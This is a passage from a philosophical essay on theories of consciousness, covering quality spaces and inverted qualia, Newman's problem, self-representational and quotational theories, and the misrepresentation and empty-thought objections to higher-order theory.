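We therefore cannot work out from a description of the distances which end is dark. We can identify card 3 as the middle one, but cards 1 and 5 have the same description, because each is four steps from one card, three from another, two from a third and one from a fourth. Yet anyone who looks at the cards can easily tell the dark end from the light one.

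Rosenthal thinks that a symmetrical space like this would in effect fold over on itself. He argues that because the relations on both sides of the axis are identical, the space would represent the qualities on each side as identical too, making one side redundant. But if we folded the series at its middle, cards 1 and 5 would coincide, and we started from the fact that they are four JNDs apart. Symmetry means that we could exchange the places without changing any distance, but there would still be just as many places, as a plain stick that looks the same when turned round still has two ends.

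Other spaces have no symmetry. Imagine seven qualities arranged as a central point with three arms of one, two and three points, where each step along an arm is one JND. Only the central point has three neighbours, so any rearrangement that preserves the distances must leave it in place. The rearrangement also cannot swap two arms, because their lengths differ, or reorder the points within an arm, because each point is a different distance from the centre. All seven points must therefore stay where they are, so the distances alone are enough to describe each quality uniquely.

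Suppose Ann and Ben both have sensations with these seven qualities, but the samples produce them in a different arrangement in Ben. For example, the sample that gives Ann the single quality on the shortest arm gives Ben the quality at the end of the longest, and vice versa. This sample is one JND from the central sample for Ann, but three JNDs away for Ben. An experimenter could discover the difference by testing which samples they can tell apart. So if each quality keeps its distances from the others, any rearrangement of the qualities in an asymmetrical space would be detectable. Many intrinsic theorists will accept this condition, since they think that red resembles orange because of what each colour is.

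But asymmetry does not rule out every undetectable difference. Ben might have seven qualities that Ann never has, arranged in the same shape. An intrinsic theorist could also deny that the distances between qualities are part of their nature. Ben might then call orange intermediate between red and yellow while having three sensations quite different from Ann's. Lyre calls this the "ultimate philosopher's fantasy", but concedes that he cannot rule it out as a metaphysical possibility.

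The link to stimuli rules out more inversions than asymmetry does. Suppose, in the example of the five greys, that the dark card produces in Ben the quality that the light card produces in Ann. Rosenthal defines the quality of dark grey as the property of Ben's states that enables him to tell the dark card from its neighbours. Whatever quality the dark card normally produces in Ben therefore counts as the quality of dark grey, and we have not described an inversion. This argument applies to the line of five as well as to the seven points on three arms, so it does not depend on asymmetry.

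But someone who thinks inversion is possible will say that Rosenthal has only decided to use "dark grey" for whatever plays a certain role, and that what it is like for Ben remains an open question. Rosenthal replies that what it is like consists in its seeming to Ben as it does when one sees something dark grey. In saying "one", he assumes that there is a single way it seems to everyone who sees it. If the card seems different to Ann and Ben, there is no such single way, and if it seems the same to both, there was no inversion to begin with. Undetectable inversion thus conflicts with Rosenthal's definition of a quality, but it does not follow that such inversion is inconceivable. He can fairly answer that his opponents' description of the case depends just as much on their own conception of a quality as something fixed by appearance alone.

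### Is human colour space symmetrical?

On a simple colour wheel with evenly spaced hues, we could turn yellow, orange and red into blue, cyan and green without changing any distance between hues. The same problem affects the eight colours in Brouwer and Heeger's ring. We can rotate the ring to eight positions, and to eight more after flipping it, so a perfectly regular ring of brain states would match the ring of colours in sixteen ways. The experimenters could tell which pattern belonged to red only because they knew when they had shown red.

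The complete human colour space is much less regular. Lyre, citing work by Clark, C. L. Hardin and Stephen Palmer, reports that we can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue. Red can also become more saturated than yellow, so it can differ more from white. If we exchanged red with yellow, these differences would reveal the exchange. Lyre concludes that colour inversion is not actually possible for humans, though he thinks the laws of nature allow creatures with symmetrical colour spaces.

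This evidence is good enough to rule out the simple exchange of whole families of hues, but the exact shape of the space depends on how researchers measure it. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which method captures the true order of experience. People also differ in which hues they pick out as pure red, yellow, green or blue.

Lyre has another argument against colour inversion, which does not depend on the shape of colour space. A dark surface in sunlight looks dark and also feels hot, because dark things absorb more heat than light ones, and he thinks inversion would conflict with such connections between the senses. In the example of the five greys, a link between one end of the series and warmth would break the symmetry, since a structuralist could then describe dark grey as the quality at the end that goes with heat. But the link need not prevent an inversion. If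 dark surfaces had always given Ben the sensations that light surfaces give Ann, he would have learned to associate *those* sensations with warmth, and would notice no conflict. Someone who already thinks inversion is possible can therefore imagine it happening with the link in place.

### Relations and what they relate

An old objection to accounts of this kind is that relations need things to relate. If red is only what is near orange, and orange only what is near red, we seem to have learned nothing about either. Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, describes the view behind this objection, that the qualities of experience are building blocks and the structure of consciousness consists in the relations between them.

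Fink and colleagues reply that an experience's place in the structure is all there is to say about what it is. Lyre compares this with a view about physics on which particles exist but have no nature beyond their relations. He imagines a universe of just three things, which are 3, 4 and 5 metres from one another. The distances distinguish each thing from the other two without our ascribing any intrinsic property to them. If all three were the same distance apart, the distances could not distinguish them.

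The illustration shows that relations can *identify* things without any mention of their intrinsic properties. It does not show that the things lack such properties, and most people would assume that anything 3 metres from something else also has some. But a relational theorist about sensory qualities need not go as far as Lyre's analogy with physics. Sensory states are presumably brain states, with chemical and electrical properties of their own. The theorist can say that a state has the quality red because of its relations to other states, just as a stone is a keystone because of its place in an arch, though it also has its own weight and shape. The objection therefore does not threaten Rosenthal's theory. Lyre can give the same answer, because he thinks that the structure of experience reduces to that of the brain.

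Given this reply, the intrinsic theorist can still suggest that the brain states' own nature determines what the experiences are like. Lyre's main argument against this is that strictly intrinsic qualities would be unrelated to each other, and so could not be similar. But intrinsic properties, such as masses, can be similar to different degrees. So we can't prefer structuralism on the grounds that it alone allows red to resemble orange.

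### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can infer only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided that there are enough of them. Suppose we list five objects, such as a spoon, a bicycle, the Moon, a violin and a shoe, and define a relation that holds between two of them if and only if they are next to each other on the list. These objects then have exactly the same structure as the series of five grey cards. So if we say only that *some* relation gives a collection this structure, we are saying only that it has five members.

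Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman that April, saying he had not really meant that we know nothing of the physical world except its structure, because he had always assumed that we perceive some relations in space and time directly. Lyre adopts a similar solution. When something touches your arm at one place and then at another, your nerves don't convey what the object is like, but the two signals travel along separate fibres, one after the other. The nervous system therefore preserves the spatial and temporal relations between the touches, and Lyre thinks that these relations connect its structure to the world.

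Rosenthal can avoid this problem more easily, because he defines his quality space by a particular relation and not by bare structure. Two members stand in that relation when a certain person can only just tell them apart by perception, and we couldn't make a spoon and a bicycle stand in it by listing them as a pair.

A milder version of the problem survives even when we specify the relation. Five sounds of increasing loudness, each one just noticeable difference (JND) from the next, share both their structure and this relation with the five greys, but seeing dark grey is quite unlike hearing a soft sound. To separate them, Rosenthal must again mention the stimuli, since one series of experiences responds to light and the other to sound. A theorist could avoid mentioning stimuli by saying that one series runs from darker to lighter and the other from softer to louder. But if "lighter" means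 a kind of difference that we know only by having visual experiences, the theorist has brought back the sort of quality that the structure was meant to replace.

Newman's objection therefore defeats the claim that abstract structure alone determines a quality. But the nature of the *relations*, or the stimuli to which the states respond, may supply what is missing, and neither is an intrinsic property of a sensation.

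### Are there any mental qualities?

If Byrne is right that there are no mental qualities of Rosenthal's kind, there is nothing to arrange in a quality space. On Rosenthal's theory, "red" means one thing when we apply it to tomatoes and another when we apply it to experiences. Byrne argues as follows:

1. If there are mental qualities, then "red" has this double meaning.
2. "Red" does not have this double meaning.
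3. Therefore, there are no mental qualities.

In support of the second premise, Byrne points out that hardly anyone except philosophers speaks of a "red experience". He thinks the phrase is an idiom like "red tape", which people must learn as a whole, so it gives us no reason to look for a special meaning of "red". Afterimages are a harder case. If you stare at a blue and green striped square and then look at a white wall, you may describe what you see as orange and pink stripes. Rosenthal takes the colour words in such descriptions to apply to the experience. Byrne replies that they apply to the stripes that seem to be on the wall, even if, as J. J. C. Smart thought, there are no such stripes. He adds that we can say an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, this ought to sound as odd as saying that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy.

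Byrne is persuasive about the word "red", but his first premise is doubtful, because people might have inner properties for which they have no everyday word. Byrne replies that the higher-order theory requires everyone to have easy access to mental qualities, since we must think about them whenever we consciously see something. Yet such a thought need not use "red" in a special sense. If you think that you are *seeing* red, you can use "red" for the tomato's colour and still ascribe a certain kind of state to yourself. Berger and Brown similarly suggest that the thought might represent you as aware of red in a distinctively visual way.

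Quality-space theory also gives a reason, independent of how we talk, to believe in mental qualities. Something about your visual states must differ when you tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Byrne could accept that your states differ and still deny that this difference is a *quality* you are aware of. He thinks Rosenthal is right to explain consciousness by our awareness of qualities, and that these qualities can exist when nobody is aware of them. But he thinks the best candidate for the quality is the red of the tomato, which remains red in a closed refrigerator. This leads him to the first-order theory that Dretske once held, on which a perception is conscious because it makes us aware of things in the world. Manzotti and Perconti (2026) similarly complain in *Quining qualia again* that qualia, as philosophers have traditionally conceived them, duplicate properties we already ascribe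 to the world.

Byrne mentions a further difficulty in a note. Suppose you see a red marble beside a green one. Your perception would seem to be both mentally red and mentally green, although these qualities are supposed to be as unlike each other as red and green. Rosenthal could appeal to his view that there are also mental qualities of location, which we can map by testing how far apart two things must be for someone to notice the difference. But a single state with the qualities red, green, left and right would have the same four qualities if the marbles changed places. Rosenthal needs the state to have parts, so that one part is red and on the left while another is green and on the right. The quality space orders the kinds of quality a person can have, but it doesn't specify how several of them combine in one experience.

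### Structure inside an experience

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory concerns this sort of structure. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) claim that an experience *is* a structure, made up of distinguishable parts and the relations that bind them. They add that an experience feels as it does because of its own structure, "not relative to something else".

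They start with the way visual space seems extended. A word you see on a page occupies a region, or "spot", of your visual field. If the spot did not include smaller spots, they argue, it would feel like a point, and if no larger spot included it, it would feel like the entire field. Neighbouring spots must also overlap, or they would seem to be at no definite distance from each other, and they must combine into larger spots, or space would seem fragmented. They then look for the same pattern in the causal powers of the brain. A grid of connected units, like those in early visual cortex, is meant to have causes and effects that include, overlap and combine in these ways. Grasso and colleagues call the project a "chemistry of experience", because a few elements and kinds of bond are meant to yield many different contents.

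A quality space relates your sensation of red to sensations of orange and green that you could have but may not be having, whereas the structure that Grasso and colleagues describe relates parts of one experience that you are having now. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* calls structures within a single experience "intra-phenomenal". They can be intrinsic to the experience, just as having longer legs than arms is intrinsic to a person.

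Lyre calls integrated information theory "the opposite of structuralism", and he is right if structuralism is the view that a quality depends on its relations to other possible experiences. But the theory shows that an intrinsic theorist does not have to regard experiences as simple or indescribable. If space can seem extended because of relations within the experience, an intrinsic property can have the kind of informative description that Rosenthal thinks it must lack.

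It is much less certain whether this helps with the red of a tomato or the hurting of a toothache. Grasso and colleagues chose space, time and the recognition of objects because we can partly discern their structure by introspection. The structure of colours, pitches and pains is harder to discern this way. They conjecture that such qualities correspond to small groups of densely interconnected units, but they present this part of the theory as a proof of concept and an open research programme.

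The theory also conflicts with Rosenthal's on a point that might in principle be testable. Grasso and colleagues predict that a change in the brain's causal structure should change the experience, even if neural activity and behaviour stay comparable. On Rosenthal's account, someone who could still make exactly the same discriminations would still have the same sensory qualities, however the causal structure had changed. An experiment could decide between the two theories only if the person's reports changed while their discriminations did not. If the reports also stayed the same, nothing the person said or did would show that the experience had changed.

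## Awareness as a part of the conscious state

If relations within an experience can be intrinsic to it, the relation between a toothache and its owner's awareness of it might be one of them. Several philosophers take this view. They agree with Rosenthal that a toothache is conscious because its owner is aware of it, but they think this awareness is part of the conscious toothache rather than a separate state. Being conscious would then be intrinsic to the whole state, although it depends on how its parts are related.

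The main attraction of this view is that it seems to rule out being aware of a conscious state you are not in. If the thought that you are in pain is separate from the pain, you could have the thought without the pain. It is harder to see how the awareness could occur alone if it is part of the pain.

### A state directed at itself

Franz Brentano gave an early version of this idea in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He thought that when you hear a tone, your hearing is directed mainly at the tone but also at itself. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, notes that Brentano called this further awareness "inner consciousness" and described it as "given alongside" the consciousness of the outer object. You don't have to stop listening to the tone to be aware of hearing it. The hearing also needs no second act to make it conscious, so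 the regress that Rosenthal stops with unconscious thoughts doesn't arise.

On Brentano's account, the awareness and its object are a single mental act that represents itself, so there are no separate parts to bind together. The awareness therefore cannot exist without its object, but it can still be inaccurate. The sentence "This sentence has nine words" refers to itself, so its object must exist, yet it is false. A state might likewise represent itself as a sensation of red when it is a sensation of green.

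Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, raises a different difficulty. Philosophers who want a scientific explanation of representation usually appeal to causes. On a simple version, your perception represents a tomato because a tomato caused it. But nothing causes itself, so a state could not represent itself in this way. How serious this difficulty is depends on how plausible causal theories are. The quality-space account instead explains representation by matching the place of a sensory state to the place of a colour, but it doesn't explain how a sensation of red could represent a sensation as well as a colour.

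### One state with two parts

Kriegel therefore considers making the awareness only a part of the conscious state, though not a part in space or time. If you are glad that the weather is nice, you must believe that it is nice, but this belief is built into your gladness rather than being a further mental act alongside it. Your awareness of seeing blue might be built into your seeing in the same way.

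Making awareness part of the conscious state does not by itself remove the causal difficulty, because a state does not cause its own parts, just as it does not cause itself. To solve this, Kriegel divides the conscious state into a sensory part and an awareness that represents it. Two parts of one thing can be causally related. For example, a hard-boiled egg is hard because it was boiled, though its hardness and its having been boiled both belong to the same egg.

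But Rosenthal also posits a perception and an awareness of it. If Kriegel merely applied the name "conscious state" to the pair, he and Rosenthal would differ only in their use of words. To avoid this, Kriegel distinguishes two kinds of whole:

A whole is a *mere sum* ⇔ it cannot cease to exist unless one of its parts does.

A whole is a *complex* ⇔ it can cease to exist while all its parts remain.

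Kriegel holds that a conscious state is a complex, which means that it exists only while its parts are joined, as a molecule exists only while its atoms are held together. A "psychologically real" process of integration joins the parts. The brain does something similar when it combines the colour and the sound of a passing car into one perception. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, quotes a more specific conjecture from Kriegel's later work. Cells in the colour area V4 might represent red while cells in the prefrontal cortex represent the activity in V4. If the two groups fired in synchrony, the person would have a single experience of red that included an awareness of it.

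Kriegel's full analysis has one more element:

A mental state is conscious if and only if it is a complex of a sensory part and an awareness that represents the whole state by representing the sensory part.

Kriegel compares this with a painting that represents a cabinet by showing only its front door. Because the awareness is part of the whole it represents, it also indirectly represents itself. He thinks this explains why we seem to be faintly aware of our own awareness whenever we experience anything.

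Phillips (2014), in *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness*, challenges the principle Kriegel relies on for this step, that whatever represents one thing also indirectly represents any complex into which that thing is highly integrated. Phillips offers counterexamples and argues that we can explain cases like seeing an apple by seeing its front surface without indirect representation. If Phillips is right, one part of Kriegel's complex represents another part, but nothing represents the whole, so the theory is no longer self-representational. Kriegel acknowledges a related worry, that what a state represents only indirectly may not appear in consciousness.

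Gennaro's "wide intrinsicality view" has similar components. An unconscious thought represents a lower-order perception or sensation but not itself, so the theory does not imply that we are always aware of our awareness. Kriegel objects that a conscious state cannot have an unconscious part, but wholes often have properties that their parts lack, as when invisible atoms make up a visible table.

It is less clear what binds Gennaro's two parts. In 1996 Gennaro wrote that we might draw the boundaries of conscious states widely, "in a way that treats consciousness as an intrinsic property of those states". Kriegel took him to mean that the perception and the thought are one state only because we choose to count them as one. Gennaro replied that he too has a complex in mind. He says the understanding unconsciously "synthesizes" the raw data of experience, and suggests that feedback loops in the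 brain might do this.

### What holds the parts together

If the conscious state has two parts, the awareness might be able to occur without its object, the sensory part. A pair of gloves cannot exist without the left glove, but the right glove can. Similarly, Kriegel's complex cannot exist without its sensory part, but that does not rule out the awareness occurring alone.

Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argues that theories of this kind therefore fail to provide the intimacy between awareness and experience that they promise. Weisberg and Rosenthal develop the point by supposing that the awareness occurs without any sensory part. Kriegel can refuse to call the result a conscious state, but the subject will still be aware of being in pain, or of seeing red. According to the transitivity principle, which Kriegel accepts, that should be enough for there to be something it is like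 for the subject. If it is not, some further "glue" must make the difference, and Weisberg and Rosenthal say that neither Kriegel nor Gennaro has adequately described it.

The parts might also fail to match. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, imagines a perception of a circle joined to an awareness of it as a perception of a square. Nothing about synchronised firing would stop the brain from binding these two together. Kriegel accepts that such cases are possible and holds that the experience would then be as the awareness represents it. But this makes it hard to see what the sensory part contributes to what the experience is like, and people make the same complaint about Rosenthal's theory.

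Gennaro says instead that when the parts do not match, there is no conscious state at all. Richard Brown, reviewing Gennaro's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this ad hoc. Gennaro holds that the concepts in the higher-order thought determine how a person experiences something, provided that the thought matches the perception. Brown argues that if the concept of green in a person's thought makes their experience like seeing green when they are perceiving green, it should do the same when they are perceiving red.

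Gennaro's feedback loops offer a partial answer. If the thought can stay active only while it receives the right signals from the perception, an unaccompanied thought would stop, and a badly mismatched one might too. This is a reasonable conjecture about the brain, but it doesn't favor the view that awareness is part of the state, because Rosenthal's two separate states could depend on the same feedback. It also doesn't settle what it would be like to have such a thought if one did last.

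Robert Van Gulick proposes a more extensive integration, in which a perception becomes conscious when the brain recruits it into a large, unified state that makes its content widely available. He thinks the organisation of this state contains an implicit self-awareness. Kidd reports a counterexample from Weisberg, in which someone's jealousy affects their mood, judgement, speech and even heartbeat, and so is thoroughly integrated with the rest of their mind, but remains unconscious. Integration on this scale may therefore unite the parts without explaining why the result is conscious.

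Weisberg and Rosenthal also cite Phillips's doubt that an awareness and a sensation could make up a single state. Kriegel's best answer is to count states by their causal powers. If the integrated whole has powers that the awareness and the sensation lack when they merely occur together, then one complex state really differs from two states, and experiments could in principle detect the difference. That would be a good reason to speak of one state, but it would not show that the unity makes the state conscious, since the brain also integrates colours with shapes in perceptions that may be unconscious.

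Kriegel uses an imaginary case from Charles Siewert to show that integration matters to consciousness. A woman with blindsight forms unprompted judgements about what is in her blind field, and then judges that she has made those judgements. Kriegel says her perception stays unconscious because it is not integrated with her higher-order judgement. Rosenthal has a simpler explanation. If her higher-order judgement is about her *judgements*, it makes her aware of herself as judging that something is there, not as seeing it.

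### Awareness that only points

Kidd offers the most ingenious reply to Weisberg. He grants that putting two states together does not by itself prevent a mismatch, but he adds a claim about how the awareness represents. The word "I" refers to whoever utters it, even if the speaker describes themselves incorrectly or not at all. So "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, though it isn't a necessary truth, since the speaker could have been somewhere else.

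Kidd proposes that awareness follows a similar rule: it represents the sensory qualities of whatever state is in the same complex. If that state is a sensation of red, the awareness represents red. If there is no complex, the awareness has no content, just as "the person next to me" refers to nobody when I am alone. So the awareness can neither lack an object nor misrepresent one. Kidd adds that this holds only because of the kind of complexes that exist in our world. He wants error to be possible in principle, because scientific theories of representation generally allow for it.

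The reply shows that awareness could be accurate without anything mysterious binding it to its object. But a blog post, *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, points out that a separate higher-order thought could use the same kind of indexical. The indexical might refer by rule to the perception that triggered the thought, instead of the perception in the same complex. This way of referring would then guarantee accuracy whether or not the awareness is part of the conscious state.

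Kidd's proposal also raises a question about what the awareness contributes. A blindfolded visitor to Paris who says "here" refers to Paris, but may have no idea where they are. An awareness that only pointed at a sensation of red might similarly pick out the right sensation without that sensation seeming like anything in particular. A better model would be a kind of pointing that also presents what it points at.

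### Quoting a sensation

When we refer to the word "swan" by putting it in quotation marks, the resulting expression contains the word itself. Papineau once suggested that we think about our experiences in a similar way, with concepts that include the experiences they are about. He used this idea to explain how we think about experiences that are already conscious, but later gave up the account. Picciuto uses the idea to explain what makes experiences conscious in the first place.

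On Picciuto's theory, you first have an unconscious perception of a swan. You then apply to it a concept with the form "this state: ___", and the perception itself fills the blank. The concept represents the perception as a state that you are in, and the two are bound together because the perception is a constituent of the completed thought. The thought cannot represent a perception that isn't there, or represent it as a different one, because it has no separate description of the perception that could be false. Picciuto does not require one brain state to be literally inside another. Similarly, if we quoted a word by underlining it instead of putting it in quotation marks, the word would still be part of what we had written.

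Coleman goes further and removes the representation. His higher-order thoughts are frames with the form "This state is present: ' ___ '". A frame displays the sensation that fills it but neither describes it nor refers to it. Coleman compares this with a picture frame, which plainly displays the picture inside it and not some other picture in the gallery. All the sensory content comes from the sensation, so an empty frame displays nothing and there is nothing it is like to have one. Coleman also considers a frame that reads "The opposite of this state is here" and encloses a sensation of red. He thinks that the subject would see red or nothing.

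Coleman is motivated by an objection to both Rosenthal and Kriegel. If you look down at a sheet of stiff blue velvet while someone presses a velvet-covered model rabbit into it from below, you see a rabbit shape. If the person then removes the rabbit and the sheet keeps its shape, you notice no change, and Coleman infers that you saw only the sheet all along. Similarly, he argues, if a thought that you are seeing red would make your experience the same with or without a sensation of red, you are never conscious of the sensation.

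This inference is too quick. Someone looking at a tomato might go on having the same visual experience after the tomato had vanished, but few people would conclude that the person had never seen it. Rosenthal can say that the thought makes us aware of a sensation in the way that a visual experience makes us aware of a tomato. Still, the comparison helps to explain the appeal of quotation, because many people expect to be more directly aware of their own pains than of tomatoes.

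Coleman's quotation explains better than Kriegel's integration or Gennaro's synthesis why awareness would match its object. Gennaro's thought contains a concept of green, which could in principle occur without a sensation of green, so he has to add a rule that the two must match. Coleman's frame contains no concept of any colour, so it needs no such rule. But this means Coleman cannot follow Rosenthal in explaining the effect of a wine-tasting course by changes in higher-order concepts. He has to say that the course changes the taster's sensations or the concepts applied to the wine.

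It is much less clear what mental quotation is. A written sentence quotes a word because of how writers use the sentence, but no one uses cells in the prefrontal cortex to quote cells in V4. Coleman tentatively suggests that the prefrontal cortex could embed activity from the visual cortex through the connections between them, but he admits he has no detailed account of the function involved. Kriegel's account of integration has the same gap, so the quotational theory better describes what the bond must achieve but doesn't better explain how the brain achieves it.

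A further objection is that quoting a word makes people aware of it only if they can already perceive the page, so a quotation in a closed book makes nobody aware of anything. Coleman answers that quotation in the mind may produce awareness without presupposing it. He compares his proposal with Newton's theory of gravity, which critics attacked because they thought only agents could tend towards one another. But Newton could calculate the orbits of planets, which gave people a reason to accept gravity before anyone could explain it. Coleman has not yet given a comparable reason to think that there is something it is like to have one unconscious state embedded in another.

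### Intrinsic to what?

Weisberg and Rosenthal describe their opponents as holding that conscious states "glow from the inside", so that a state's intrinsic properties alone determine what it is like to be in it. Kriegel and Gennaro could accept this description, because they count the awareness of a toothache as part of the conscious toothache, but they would add that there is nothing it is like to have the sensory part alone. Block would reject this addition wherever we draw the boundary of the state, because he thinks a sensation can have its phenomenal character without any higher-order awareness. Rosenthal could count a perception and the thought about it as one state without changing anything else in his theory.

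Whether even the whole toothache, ache and awareness together, is intrinsically conscious depends on what representation is. If an awareness represents an ache only because aches have usually caused such awareness, the awareness in a person's exact duplicate with no past might represent nothing. Being conscious would then be an extrinsic property even of the whole toothache. Brentano's self-directed act comes closest to what opponents of higher-order theory mean by "intrinsic", since it has no separate awareness that we could remove, but whether it is conscious would also depend on the past if representation does.

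Coleman's theory avoids this dependence because a frame contains its picture regardless of what happened beforehand. The theory also separates the two questions about phenomenal character. The ache supplies all of the aching quality, and the frame does not change it. Coleman can therefore agree with an intrinsic theorist that the quality belongs to the ache in itself, while holding that nobody feels the ache until a thought quotes it.

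## When higher-order awareness is wrong or has no object

Coleman's frames need sensations to fill them, so a frame could never display a sensation that is not there. But Rosenthal's higher-order states are thoughts, and thoughts can be false or about things that do not exist, as when a child thinks that Santa Claus is jolly. You might therefore think that you are seeing red while you are seeing green, or while you are in no visual state at all.

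Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three cases. In each, you have the same thought, that you yourself are seeing red, and it does not seem to you that you inferred this. In the accurate case, you are seeing red. In the misrepresentation case, you are seeing green, so your awareness ascribes to you a state other than the one you are in. In the empty case, you are in no visual state, so the state that your awareness ascribes to you does not exist. What it is like for you depends on whether your experience follows the thought or the visual state:

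| Case | Your thought | Your visual state | What it is like if experience follows the thought | What it is like if experience follows the visual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | that you are seeing red | red | like seeing red | like seeing red |
| Misrepresentation | that you are seeing red | green | like seeing red | like seeing green |
| Empty | that you are seeing red | none | like seeing red | like nothing |

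### Levine's dilemma

Karen Neander raised a difficulty about misrepresentation in 1998, and Joseph Levine developed it in 2001. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, reports Levine's version as a dilemma. Suppose you have a visual state of green but a higher-order thought that you are seeing red. If your experience is like seeing red, the thought determines what it is like and the visual state contributes nothing. If it is like seeing green, the visual state determines this and the thought contributes nothing. Either answer conflicts with higher-order theorists' aim of explaining conscious experience by the two states together.

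Saying that it is like seeing green looks worse for a higher-order theorist because, as Lau and Brown observe in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations*, if experience follows the first-order state, we have in a sense rejected the higher-order approach. Rosenthal says that it is like seeing red. On his theory, the visual state is not conscious on its own, so it can affect what your experience is like only by causing a thought. He denies that the state therefore has no function. Unconscious perceptions affect how quickly people respond to later stimuli, and they probably contribute to the Stroop effect, in which people find it harder to process a colour word printed in a different colour. In the misrepresentation case, your visual state would presumably still help you to pick out limes, even though your experience would be like seeing red.

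That is a good answer to the charge that the visual state is useless. But it means accepting that the visual state is not part of what makes the experience like seeing red, even when the higher-order thought is accurate. Rosenthal thinks this will trouble only those who already believe that the properties responsible for perception also determine what it is like. He says the only reason anyone has offered for this belief is that it seems that way to us. But on his theory we could not expect to notice if the belief were false, since we are aware of our perceptions only as our higher-order thoughts represent them. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that we cannot check these thoughts against another source, as we can check a stick that looks bent in water by running a hand along it.

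A "joint-determination" view might avoid the dilemma. Brown describes it in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, and he and Hakwan Lau have also discussed it. On this view, the higher-order state only points to the first-order state, as in the thought "I am in *that* state". The pointing determines that you are having an experience, and the first-order state determines exactly what the experience is like. Without a first-order state to point to, you would have a partial experience, of seeing something but no particular colour.

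This division of labour is coherent. A slide projector has a similar one, in which the lamp produces the picture on the wall and the slide determines what it shows. Brown objects that the view gives up much of what the higher-order theory was supposed to explain. He asks why, if the red comes from the first-order state, there is no red experience when nothing points to that state, and how merely pointing to it could make someone aware of its quality. He thinks the view would make more sense if the first-order state had a primitive redness. Most higher-order theorists would not want to say that, because they hoped to do without such qualities.

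A simpler response would be to add to the theory that misrepresentation never happens. Rosenthal points out that he could add this, because his theory allows misrepresentation but doesn't predict it. Critics would still be dissatisfied, and he infers that they are really objecting to his separation of a state's quality from its being conscious. He defends this separation by arguing that conscious sensations of red, green and blue are all conscious but differ in quality. A critic could reply that being conscious is a general property and these qualities are specific forms of it. Rosenthal answers that thoughts can be conscious although they arguably have no sensory qualities. He adds that a general property is distinct from its specific forms anyway, as being a chemical element is distinct from being gold.

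Rosenthal adds that if the two properties are distinct, we need a special reason to deny that one could misrepresent the other. But distinctness alone does not make misrepresentation possible. Being an element is distinct from being gold, but it cannot misrepresent a thing's being gold, because it does not represent anything. An intrinsic theorist can accept that being conscious and being red are distinct properties of a sensation, and add that neither represents the other. Error is possible only on theories that explain consciousness by representation, including self-representational theories such as Kriegel's.

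### Block's argument

Levine's dilemma forces higher-order theorists to choose between two unattractive descriptions of the misrepresentation case. In a 2011 article called "The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct", Block argued that the empty case exposes an incoherence in the theory itself. We can reconstruct his argument as a set of four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who has a suitable higher-order thought is in a conscious state.
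2. A state is conscious only if its subject has a suitable higher-order thought about it.
3. Someone could have a suitable higher-order thought about a state that does not exist, and have no other higher-order thoughts.
4. Nobody can be in a conscious state that does not exist.

A thought is "suitable" if it meets Rosenthal's conditions, such as being an assertion and not seeming to come from inference. Suppose Ann thinks she is seeing red, but she is in no visual state and has no other higher-order thoughts. Claim 1 implies that she is in a conscious state, claim 4 that this state exists, and claim 2 that she has a suitable thought about it. But her only higher-order thought is about a perception of red that does not exist. That thought exists, but it isn't conscious because she has no thought about it. Ann therefore both is and is not in a conscious state.

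The first two claims state the theory, and the third seems to follow from the fact that thoughts can be about things that do not exist. The fourth sounds like common sense. Higher-order theorists have responded in different ways, and each of the four claims has been given up by at least one of them.

### Keeping empty thoughts from being conscious

Gennaro rejects claim 3 because the feedback loops he posits might prevent you from having a thought about seeing red when you have no visual state, or one very different from seeing red. If so, you could mistake seeing green for seeing turquoise, but never for seeing red.

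The brain may well work like this, but that would not be enough to answer Block. If a device stops a fire alarm from ringing unless there is a fire, the bell still makes all the noise. Similarly, if the content of your thought settles what your experience is like, it does so even if the thought never occurs alone. Claims 1 and 2 are also meant to explain what being conscious consists in, so they should not contradict each other even in a merely possible case. Gennaro would have to show that an empty thought is impossible in principle, or that it would not make anyone conscious. The second option would mean giving up claim 1 instead.

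Jonah Wilberg gave up claim 1 in 2010. Berger explains in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that, on Wilberg's "No Consciousness Account", a higher-order thought makes a state conscious only if the state exists and the thought represents it roughly accurately. Ann therefore only *seems* to be in a conscious state. When the thought misrepresents a state that does exist, that state can still be conscious in some respects. If you see a green apple but think you are seeing a red one, you consciously see an apple, but your perception is not conscious with respect to its colour.

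Wilberg cites Rosenthal's example of having a name on the tip of your tongue. You are aware that you know who wrote a certain book, but your knowledge that it was Joyce is not conscious. Wilberg takes this to show that a thought can make a state conscious only if it accurately represents the state's distinguishing features. Berger replies that the example shows only that you lack a thought about knowing that it was *Joyce*. On Berger's account, you do have the thought that you know the author's name, and you are conscious of yourself as knowing it.

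Berger also objects that Wilberg breaks the connection between consciousness and what people say about their experience. Ann would sincerely report that she was seeing red. We normally accept such reports without investigating the speaker's visual system, and Berger thinks this is because we assume that if it seems to someone that they are in a state, that is enough for consciousness. Wilberg had anticipated the objection and answered that people sometimes make up a story about their experience without realising it. Berger replies that if it really seems to them that they are in the state they describe, there is no reason to think their conscious state is a different one.

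The appeal to reports is not decisive, because reports can be reliable evidence without being infallible. The difficulty for Wilberg is Ann's strange position. It seems to her that she is seeing red, in the same way as it does to someone who is, yet there is nothing it is like for her, and she could not discover this by reflecting on her experience. Wilberg could say that "seeming" here means only that she has an unconscious thought, which nobody should expect to feel like anything. But then a higher-order theorist needs some reason to expect the same thought to result in an experience when it is true.

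### Being in a state that does not exist

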